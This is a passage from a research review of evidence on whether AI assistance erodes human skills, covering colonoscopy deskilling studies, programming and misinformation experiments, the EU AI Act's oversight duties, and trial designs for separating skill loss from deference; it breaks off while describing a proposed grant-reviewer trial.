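The ICML 2026 trial tested rules about AI use in reviewing. Kim and colleagues took papers whose authors would accept AI-assisted reviewing and randomly moved a tenth of them to reviewers who were banned from using AI. The rest could go to reviewers who were allowed to use AI to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the papers. The average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 otherwise, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Where some AI use was allowed, reviews were about 7% longer and senior reviewers rated them slightly better, partly because they were longer.

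The trial can't rule out that AI contributed to the higher scores at ICLR 2024. So many people ignored the ban that the detector classified only 59% of reviews in the banned group as human-written, compared with 37% in the other group. Even if every AI-assisted review scored 0.14 points higher, a difference of 22 percentage points in AI use would raise the average by only 0.03 points, which the trial could easily have missed.

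About three quarters of the reviewers who used AI said that it saved time, and about as many said that it improved their reviews. At another conference, AAAI 2026, the organisers supplied AI-written reviews alongside the human ones. Baumann and colleagues report that people surveyed there preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But the respondents also thought that the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and overemphasised minor issues.

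### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias in law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk AI system must reach the organisation using it in a form that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on its output automatically, and to decide in any particular situation not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

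For some biometric systems, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties are therefore more likely to cover software that screens job applicants than software that screens grant proposals or scientific papers.

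Article 14 gives a reviewer the power to override, but it doesn't limit the burden an override may place on her or require anyone to find out what became of rejected applicants. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act focuses on AI providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also argues that a duty about awareness is difficult to enforce. A company can easily prove that it issued a warning, but it is much harder to prove that a reviewer with forty applications left was still aware of it. Even awareness may not be enough, since people whom Vicente and Matute warned about AI errors still made more mistakes than people who had never used the AI.

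## Performance when the AI is taken away

A right to override the AI is of little use to a reviewer who can no longer do the job without it. She will also struggle if the system breaks down or her employer stops paying for it. To find out whether long use of AI causes this dependence, researchers have to measure how well people perform without it, preferably both before they start using it and after some time. Few have done this with experts at work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills, and that study concerns colonoscopy.

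### Four colonoscopy centres in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if not removed. AI systems for colonoscopy mark anything in the video that looks like a growth.

Clinics commonly judge a doctor by her adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas each patient has, so the rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. It is still useful, because higher rates are associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

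*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the equipment automatically switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors went on doing many colonoscopies without it. The baseline was about three months of colonoscopies from before the AI arrived. The study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

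The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). After it was introduced, they found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (margin of error 0.53 to 0.89), which is equivalent to a fall of about seven points from 28.4% (margin of error two to 11).

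The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as they had before (0.063 per colonoscopy, against 0.062). This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the margin of error includes a drop of nearly half in the detection rate.

### What else changed that winter

The two periods differed in more than the use of AI. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors who do almost twice as many procedures may rush, but these figures exclude the screening procedures that had stopped, so the doctors may not have been much busier overall. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors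 spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped to settle this.

The patients changed too. More were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The adjustment only divided patients into under 60 and 60 or over, so it could have missed a shift in age within either group. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. In a comment reprinted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, partly because other factors may have influenced the result.

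The five women among the 19 doctors did about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The rate also fell most at the centre where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Regression could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but it could explain the fall in the average only if the doctors as a whole had been lucky in the first period.

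With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies, which is the hardest figure to explain. It is lower than the same doctors' rate before they had any AI, although the difference could be chance. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI had raised detection by an average of 8.1 points, so one might have expected about 36%. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully by then, whether or not the AI was on.

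Budzyń and colleagues favour the second explanation and apply it to the randomised trials as well. If working with AI had also made the doctors in those trials worse at unaided colonoscopy, the comparison would have exaggerated the AI's benefit. Their own data can't distinguish a decline in the doctors' skill from a change in the patients. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the paper "indicates that AI still spots more cancers overall", but the paper compared detection of adenomas, not cancers, and the AI's lead over unaided colonoscopy in the same months was only 2.9 points, or little more than one standard error.

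### Lost ability or less attention

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. People who have spent decades learning what adenomas look like are unlikely to forget it in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they had AI. A doctor who has learned to wait for a mark on the screen may keep waiting for one when the AI is off. This would be a change in effort or habit, which she might be able to reverse as soon as somebody pointed it out, though the harm to patients whose adenomas she had missed would be the same.

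The journal later published several letters about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter has the same title as the study, propose that the doctors reallocated their skills. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to the rest. A doctor with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel, or on deciding which growths matter. On this view, the change is dangerous only if the hospital doesn't preserve enough unaided ability for times when the AI fails or misleads. That may well be right in principle, but the study has no data on how well the doctors did the other parts of the job, so there is no evidence that they gained anything to offset the adenomas they missed.

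Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more that the detection rate doesn't count sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect could be greater for these lesions, because spotting them takes more mental effort. They describe their study as hypothesis-generating and say the field now needs clinical studies to establish whether the effect is real.

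### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since provided a partial test. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. (Mori is an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian study.) The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

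| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Seven inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. Among the experienced doctors, three did better than at the start and three did worse.

The Norwegian and Polish studies could be measuring the same modest decline, although their results seem to conflict. In the Norwegian study, after allowing for which doctors did the procedures, the experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would be a fall of about five percentage points. The Polish estimate was 0.69, and the difference between the two estimates is a little less than two standard errors.

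The studies also measured different things. The Norwegian count omits polyps under 5 mm, so a doctor who had started to miss only the smallest adenomas would show no decline. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI weakens people's habit of searching, the habit may return once they stop using it. That would fit both results, but nobody has shown it happening. A brief dip in performance would also be hard to see in the Norwegian figures, because they average over the whole last phase.

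In a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors used AI for some colonoscopies and not for others. According to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026), detection without AI kept improving, particularly among doctors who were already good at it. The Japanese researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* suggests that these doctors may have learned from the AI. However, three years of ordinary practice could also have improved their detection, and could have hidden some loss of skill.

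More worryingly, Henry and East noticed in the same data that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The reply argues that the cancers, which averaged two centimetres across, were too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. This is plausible, but if the groups differed that much, their adenoma rates are also hard to compare, which weakens the rest of the study.

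### Accountants and pilots

The older evidence of skill loss comes from automation without AI. The clearest example is still the accountants Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied. The accountants had forgotten how to do routine tasks, which inattention doesn't explain. They had almost entirely stopped doing those tasks, whereas the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

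Budzyń and colleagues' reply cites *Flying the needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. Bainbridge had expected operators to lose knowledge as well as manual control. A colonoscopy requires both, but a reviewer relies almost entirely on knowledge. The accountants are therefore the closer comparison for the reviewer, though they followed fixed procedures and she makes judgements.

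### Trainees who learned with AI

AI could keep a beginner from ever acquiring the skill by doing the work for her, or it could teach her by showing her what she missed.

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, clearly found more polyps while they had the AI. After the AI was removed, their detection rate was still 4.4 points higher than at the start, but the doctors with the highest rates did most of the procedures in that last phase. After adjusting for this, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (1.03 times, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 1.34), so the AI had helped while they used it but hadn't measurably taught them anything. They had also had about 17 months more practice by then, which might have hidden a loss of skill, although Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that detection improved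 with time.

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report a more encouraging result from Poland, with the same make of AI that Budzyń and colleagues studied. They compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies each did without AI after qualifying. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others, and sessile lesions in 12.5% against 7.1%. They also seem to have spent almost a minute longer inspecting the bowel, though this information was missing for 38% of procedures. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts in training taught these doctors to look carefully.

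The study compared three doctors who trained with AI to three who trained without it. The margin of error for adenomas (2.9 to 7.6 points) is small because there were 6,000 patients, but it doesn't account for differences between the doctors. Detection rates among trainees have ranged from 14% to 36% in other research, so two groups of three could easily differ by five points for reasons unrelated to AI. Even if all three AI-trained doctors had done better than all three others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The study shows that people can train with AI and become good at working without it, but it can't show that the AI made them better.

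A meta-analysis of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, confirms that AI helps trainees while it is on. It lists the effect on their later unaided work as the priority for future research. The medical trainees in He, Li and colleagues' lung-scan experiment did slightly better unaided if they had used AI in the workshop beforehand, so AI may have some teaching effect outside colonoscopy too.

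### What the software engineers didn't learn

The software engineers in the Anthropic trial, who averaged 50% on the quiz with an AI assistant and 67% without one, were learning something new. According to DevClass (2026), the task used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the 52 had used before.

The quiz had 14 questions, so if all of them counted equally, the gap was between two and three questions. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* says the engineers with AI did particularly badly on debugging, which means finding and fixing faults in code. This matters because people need debugging skills to catch an AI's mistakes. Anthropic gives the same concern as a reason for the research, since people will still have to find errors and oversee AI when more coding is automated.

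How the engineers used the assistant may have mattered more than whether they had it. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, about the same as people without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose their own approach, and those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. Only about 26 people had the assistant, so each group was very small.

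*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who had AI with 26 who didn't. Those without AI scored higher on a quiz about the content, both straight after the session and 48 hours later. When asked after 48 hours to recall a line of their own code, 41% of the students with AI couldn't recall any, compared with 4% of those without it. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks (11.4 minutes, against 5.9), and people remember more of what they spend longer on. Remembering a line of code is also very different from being able to program.

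These students and engineers used general assistants that would do the work if asked, but teaching systems can withhold the answer. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The tutor made them complete the reasoning steps themselves.

*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 54 people learning to solve programming problems. Learners gained the most when the AI was part of a structured environment in which they wrote, ran and corrected their own code. They gained less with an ordinary chatbot or with a language model that played the teacher. Every group used AI, so the trial can show that the type of AI matters, but not that any of the three types was better than a textbook.

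*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds the same pattern across controlled experiments: AI can raise performance on the task at hand while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, and the outcome depends heavily on how people interact with it. An employer who sees only the finished work would miss this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* shows why, using records from 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Two users can submit equally good AI-assisted work even though one used AI to practise more and the other used it to avoid practising. Results from supervised competitions that ban AI are consistent with their qualifying rounds admitting the first kind of user and excluding the second. However, users chose their own approach, so the records can't show how much skill the AI added or prevented.

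### Four weeks of judging the news

Most people who ask a chatbot whether a story is true are neither experts nor in training. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study presented at a conference in April 2026, followed 67 such people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake, discussed each item with GPT-4o, and judged it again. They then judged new items without help.

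According to the abstract, AI raised accuracy by 21% and unaided performance fell by 15.3%. Both figures are in percentage points, and they come from different comparisons.

- The rise of 21 points is the average difference between people's first and second judgements of the same items, before and after the conversation.
- The fall of 15.3 points is between the first session and the last, in people's accuracy on the new items they judged straight after using the AI.

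The rise mostly shows that people accepted correct answers. Rani and colleagues had tested the AI on 55 items and removed the six it got wrong, so following it was nearly always right. When people's first judgement was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations.

The fall is harder to interpret. If people had lost some lasting ability, they should also have done worse at the start of the last session, two weeks after they had last used the AI. Their accuracy then was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first session, but the margin of error runs from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise, so the difference could be chance. Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain part of the larger fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions. The evidence for lasting damage is therefore much weaker than the abstract's phrase "long-term misinformation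 detection abilities" suggests.

Accuracy on fake items dropped by about 26 points over the four weeks, while accuracy on real ones hardly changed. People seem to have become worse at telling the two apart, at least in the minutes after using the AI. If they had simply become more willing to believe everything, their accuracy on real items would have risen.

The study had no comparison group without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't establish that AI caused even the short-term fall. People might have done worse in the third session anyway, because they were bored or the new items happened to be harder.

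When the AI asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better on fake items afterwards, which hints that such questions help people learn. This comes from an exploratory analysis of many conversational strategies, some of which would look helpful by chance, but it fits the result for the AI tutor that made students do their own reasoning. People's own impressions of what they had learned were unreliable, since some said the AI had taught them to spot fakes even though the group's unaided accuracy was falling.

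*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) studied people solving logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help in the middle phase later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people who find puzzles difficult are more likely to ask for help, so some of that gap probably existed before they asked. The paper uses a statistical model to separate initial ability from later change. It also reports that people did worse without AI afterwards than their results with it suggested, which is true whatever caused the gap.

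### Grading the evidence for each group

For experts, the evidence that AI lowers unaided performance is weak to moderate. The Polish study measured something that matters to patients, but too much else changed at the same time, and the Norwegian trial found no significant fall. The evidence that AI makes experts lose an ability, rather than pay less attention, is weaker still. The best reason to expect such a loss is the accountants' experience, which applies mainly to tasks people stop doing altogether, so a reviewer who judges every other proposal herself is at less risk than one who hasn't judged any for five years.

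The evidence for trainees is stronger, because the Anthropic trial was randomised and the students' results agree with it. Together they are moderately good evidence that people learn less from a task if an AI does much of it for them. But they cover only hours or days, and nobody has yet followed a large group of trainees through a whole course with and without AI. There is also moderate evidence that AI designed for teaching can help people learn. Weaker evidence, from six doctors, suggests that those who train with an ordinary detection system can end up at least as good without it.

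The evidence of lasting harm to lay people is very weak. It comes mainly from data on 67 people, with no comparison group, whose unaided accuracy at the start of each session didn't fall significantly. There is better evidence that they didn't improve after three sessions with an AI that was almost always correct, which is a reason not to count on people learning to spot fake news just by asking a chatbot about it.

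## Study designs that separate skill loss from deference

A before-and-after comparison like the Polish colonoscopy study can show that unaided performance declined. But as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, it can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or the mix of cases, or from longer-running trends. To separate them, researchers have to create situations in which each of these causes would produce a different result.

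### Five explanations for a poor result

Suppose a foundation's reviewer makes worse decisions after a year with an AI system than she did before. She may have lost skill, or she may be trying less hard. This year's proposals may be harder. She may never have learned part of the job, for instance because the foundation began funding a new kind of project after it adopted the AI. Or she may be sensibly following an AI that is usually right, and the foundation happened to check cases where it was wrong.

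The table shows what each explanation predicts. The standard cases are proposals of known difficulty that she hasn't seen before.

| Explanation | Standard cases without AI | With a large reward for accuracy | After brief renewed practice | Seeded errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost ability** | Worse than her earlier score | Still worse | Improves quickly | Misses errors she would once have caught, even when she checks |
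| **Lowered effort** | Worse, if the test feels like ordinary work | Back to her earlier score | Little further gain once she is trying | Misses many, but catches more when paid to |
| **Harder cases** | Same as before | Same as before | Same as before | Catches as many as before |
| **Skill never learned** | Low, with no better score to fall from | Still low | Improves slowly, like a beginner | Misses them, even when she checks |
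| **Deference that was right on average** | Same as before | Same as before | Same as before | Follows many, though she can solve the same cases alone |

Rewards and practice help most people a little, so researchers need to compare reviewers who have used the AI with similar reviewers who never had it. A gap between the two groups can have several causes at once. If reviewers who have used the AI score 65% on the standard cases and the others score 75%, the gap is ten points. If a large reward raises the scores to 71% and 77%, the gap narrows to six points, so lowered effort probably accounts for about four of the original ten.

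The practice column is the hardest to interpret. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says deskilling is in principle the most straightforward of these problems to treat, because the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. But a doctor who regains her old detection rate after ten colonoscopies may have relearned something or may just have stopped waiting for a mark on the screen. Testing her with a reward before the practice would help distinguish the two.

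Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to separate effort from ability in experiments with 1,222 people. In the second experiment, some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they solved fraction problems, and a control group did not. The researchers removed the AI without warning for the last three problems. People who had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the control group, and skipped 10%, compared with 7%. Skipping therefore accounts for about half of the six-point gap, although the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

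The researchers treat skipping as a measure of motivation, independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But people may also skip a problem because they can't solve it, and people who aren't trying can enter any number instead of skipping. Pay didn't depend on accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding accuracy would have closed the gap. The control group had also just solved 11 problems on their own, so the gap may reflect practice that the AI group missed rather than a loss of skill.

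In a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students, unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%, but students who had used it did 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) also cautions that a drop straight after access ends may reflect motivation or adjustment to the new conditions.

### First judgements and seeded errors

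*Evaluating how artificial intelligence affects clinicians’ decisions when interpreting wrist X-rays* (2026), an entry in the public trial registry ISRCTN, describes an Oxford study from February 2026 in which 28 clinicians recorded a diagnosis for each X-ray, then saw the AI's output and could change their answer. The researchers planned to analyse agreement separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. They also planned to compare a brief display with a detailed one, but everyone saw a given X-ray in the same format, so any difference between the formats could be due to the X-rays themselves.

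If a foundation collected first judgements for months instead of in one session, it would have a running record of unaided performance. However, reviewers who know that the AI's answer comes next may not try very hard. Each first judgement also gives them practice, so asking for one on every proposal could prevent the skill loss the study is meant to detect. It is safer to ask for them on a small, random share of proposals.

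The result of a seeded-error test depends on the comparison group. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who got error-free advice from a language model made the right first-choice diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose advice contained errors. That gap combines the harm of bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. If doctors with no AI would have scored 80%, for example, the bad advice lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points.

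The share of wrong advice in a study also affects its results. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases and planted serious errors in the advice on three of them. When half the advice is wrong, doctors can score better just by trusting all of it less, but doing the same in ordinary work would make them perform worse with an AI that is right 95% of the time. Researchers should therefore keep the error rate close to the AI's normal one, or at least report results for right and wrong advice separately.

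Some people who make the same mistake as an AI would have made it without the AI's help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a simulation that randomly assigned whether the doctor had AI for each case. With this design, researchers can take how often doctors reach the AI's wrong diagnosis when they can see it and subtract how often they reach it when they can't.

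Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, lists another 2026 study of reliance, in which a planned 159 intern doctors in Palestine take the same radiology exam with three AI arrangements. Like the Oxford study, it doesn't test for skill loss.

### Taking the AI away at random

A system can also withhold its advice on randomly chosen cases, so that cases with and without AI should be equally hard on average. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the difference in accuracy between the two sets of cases the tool-removal cost, and warns that it measures neither skill loss nor dependence. For example, if an upgrade raises accuracy with the AI from 85% to 90% while unaided accuracy stays at 70%, the difference grows from 15 points to 20 without any loss of skill.

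Skill loss would show up as a fall in the unaided score over the months. The researchers would still need a control group, because something else could have caused the fall. Working on cases without the AI also gives people practice, so a study that withholds the AI often may find less loss than normal use would cause.

This only works if the cases are chosen at random. The Polish centres switched the AI on and off by date, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it is unclear from the published account whether all the later unaided patients were randomly assigned to that group.

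A much larger British project could collect useful data of this kind. ISRCTN's *Prospective clinical evaluation of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2026) describes SAMURAI-Pro, in which hospitals compare periods with the AI on and off. It is recruiting until the end of 2028. Comparing early "off" periods with later ones would show whether clinicians' unaided accuracy had changed. But the registered outcomes are the AI's accuracy, its technical performance, its effects on services and the views of staff and patients, not clinicians' unaided accuracy. Whether to randomise is also decided separately for each part of the project.

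### A baseline and a control group

The most direct test of skill loss is to measure everyone's unaided performance, give the AI to a random half, and measure everyone's unaided performance again later. Researchers can then calculate a difference-in-differences:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the AI users' unaided scores before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are the control group's. If the detection rate at similar clinics without AI had fallen from 28% to 25% during the winter when the Polish doctors' rate fell by six points, the estimate would be −6 − (−3) = −3, a loss of three points instead of six.

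Comparing the change in AI users' scores with the change in a control group's scores assumes parallel trends, meaning both would have changed by the same amount without the AI. Researchers can check whether the groups' scores moved together before the AI was introduced, but they can't observe how the AI users' scores would have changed afterwards without it. Random assignment makes the assumption reasonable because it leaves no systematic difference between the groups.

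The assumption is much weaker if people choose their own group. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, the control group consisted of clinicians who had never switched the AI on or hadn't kept using it. Perhaps the busiest clinicians adopted it, or those who were already slowest at writing notes, and their work might have changed differently even without AI. Comparisons are also harder when groups start at different levels. If one group falls from 40% to 30% and another from 20% to 15%, the first has fallen by more percentage points, but both have fallen by a quarter. Researchers should therefore choose which scale to use before they see the data.

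The result also depends on what the control group does in the meantime. Trattner proposes comparing AI users both with people who practise the same task unaided and with people who don't practise at all. In Trattner's made-up example, people later score 70% if they practised with AI, 70% if they practised alone and 60% if they didn't practise, so the AI users learned as much as those who practised alone. A foundation that wants to know how the AI affects its reviewers should compare them with reviewers who do the same job without it.

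Scores obtained with AI can't replace a test without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI help finished a board game with an average of 27.3 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without help. The advantage was no longer reliable after the AI was removed, and players who had done better with AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31).

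When researchers can't assign AI directly, they can randomise how costly it is to use, as *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* did with puzzle solvers. Weaker solvers may choose to ask for more help, but this doesn't bias a comparison between people randomly assigned different costs. However, the paper measures correct answers per minute, which falls if people become either slower or less accurate, so such studies should also report speed and accuracy separately.

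### Testing again later

A second unaided test some weeks after the first shows whether a loss lasts. Trattner suggests waiting one to two weeks, or longer for studies of professional use. De Jong (2026) notes in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most studies of AI-assisted decisions last a single session. The longer studies that de Jong discusses examine trust and reliance over time, but do not establish whether people keep their ability to reason independently.

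Researchers also have to control what people do between the tests. If reviewers go back to judging proposals alone for a month, they are practising, and the second test measures how well they have recovered. If they do no reviewing, they may get rusty for reasons unrelated to AI, so the control group should take the same break.

Every participant should take the second test, whatever their earlier results. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians*, 41.2% of the doctors who had completed a project with a language model could complete a new one without it after a two-week break. This figure excludes doctors who had used the model but hadn't completed the first project.

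### The trouble with crossover trials

In a crossover trial, everyone works both with and without the AI, half in one order and half in the other. The MIT Solve experiment used a version of this design. Researchers compare each person's results in the two conditions, so they need fewer participants. The usual analysis assumes that the first condition doesn't affect the second. Researchers often leave a gap between the two, called a washout, to make this assumption more likely to hold.

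In a crossover trial, skill lost during the first condition affects performance in the second. The trial will miss the loss if the washout period between conditions is long enough for people to recover, but the loss will distort the comparison if the period is too short.

Suppose a trial tests everyone both with and without an AI, and half of them use the AI first. People score 80% with the AI in either order. Without it, they score 70% if they haven't used it yet and 64% if they have, which averages 67%. The AI therefore appears to add 13 points, although it adds only 10 for someone who has never used it. The other three points come from the drop in unaided scores after using the AI, so the trial counts part of the harm as a benefit.

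The gap between the 64% and the 70% could reflect skill loss, but it could also reflect practice or tiredness, because the scores come from different people at different times. Adding a group that works alone both times would let the researchers separate these explanations.

The carry-over can also be positive. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some of the benefit of AI remained when people answered follow-up questions without it. In a crossover trial, this would lead to an underestimate of how much the AI helped.

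Two recent medical studies tested doctors with and without AI, in opposite orders. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, doctors worked on 30 scans with AI and on the same scans without it three weeks later. The researchers reasoned that any memory of the scans would help the doctors in the unaided session, making the study less likely to overestimate the AI's benefit. But if using the AI had made the doctors less careful, this fixed order would have made an overestimate more likely. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists who had never used the AI read 100 heart scans alone before they read 100 with it. The AI couldn't have influenced the unaided readings, but the study couldn't detect skill loss because the cardiologists didn't read scans alone again afterwards.

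### Introducing the AI one site at a time

An organisation that plans to give everyone the AI can still create a control group by introducing it site by site in random order. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* recommends this kind of rollout, with a measure of expertise before the AI arrives. It also recommends giving some people, chosen at random, extra training to replace the practice they have lost. If expertise declines only among people without the training, lack of practice is probably the cause.

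Sites that already have the AI make poor controls. Suppose unaided performance falls by one point for every month of AI use, and site A gets the AI in January and site B in July. Between July and the end of December, both sites fall by six points, so a researcher who used A as the control for B would find no effect. The controls have to be sites that are still waiting for the AI, so the last site must wait at least as long as the skill takes to decline.

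Researchers can also study people who happen to adopt AI at different times. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. They estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. These estimates again depend on parallel trends. That assumption could fail if students turn to AI because they are falling behind, since they would probably have done worse in the exams anyway.

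### How many cases a study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, a study needs

n = 7.85 × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / 0.06² ≈ 820

colonoscopies in each group. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and threshold.

That calculation treats every colonoscopy as independent, but colonoscopies by the same doctor tend to have similar results. If each doctor does 40 and the correlation between two results from the same doctor is 0.02 (an illustrative value), the study needs 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78 times as many colonoscopies, or about 1,460 by 37 doctors in each group. With this correlation, fewer than 17 doctors per group would not be enough, however many colonoscopies each of them did.

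A baseline test can reduce these numbers, depending on how researchers use it. Subtracting each doctor's baseline result removes lasting differences between doctors but adds the random error of another measurement. If each doctor also does 40 colonoscopies at baseline, a difference-in-differences analysis needs about 1,610 follow-up colonoscopies per group, more than a study with no baseline. In a randomised trial, researchers can instead use the baseline to predict each doctor's later result, then compare the groups on the difference between actual and predicted results. This needs only about 1,170 follow-up colonoscopies per group.

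Pedersen and colleagues planned the Norwegian trial to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, and calculated that they needed 688 colonoscopies per phase from each experience group. The standard formula gives about 1,370 per phase, so 688 from each group is enough only if the two groups are combined. The inexperienced doctors ended up with 678 colonoscopies before the AI and 476 after it, so the trial had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a five-point fall among them.

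A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that people kept their skills. To show that they did, researchers must decide in advance the largest loss that would be unimportant, say three points, and the whole margin of error must lie within that limit.

### A trial for grant reviewers

These designs can be combined to measure deference, conformity and skill loss in one trial. Reviewers work in panels of five and vote before any discussion. Because colleagues influence each other, chance assigns whole panels to one of three groups:

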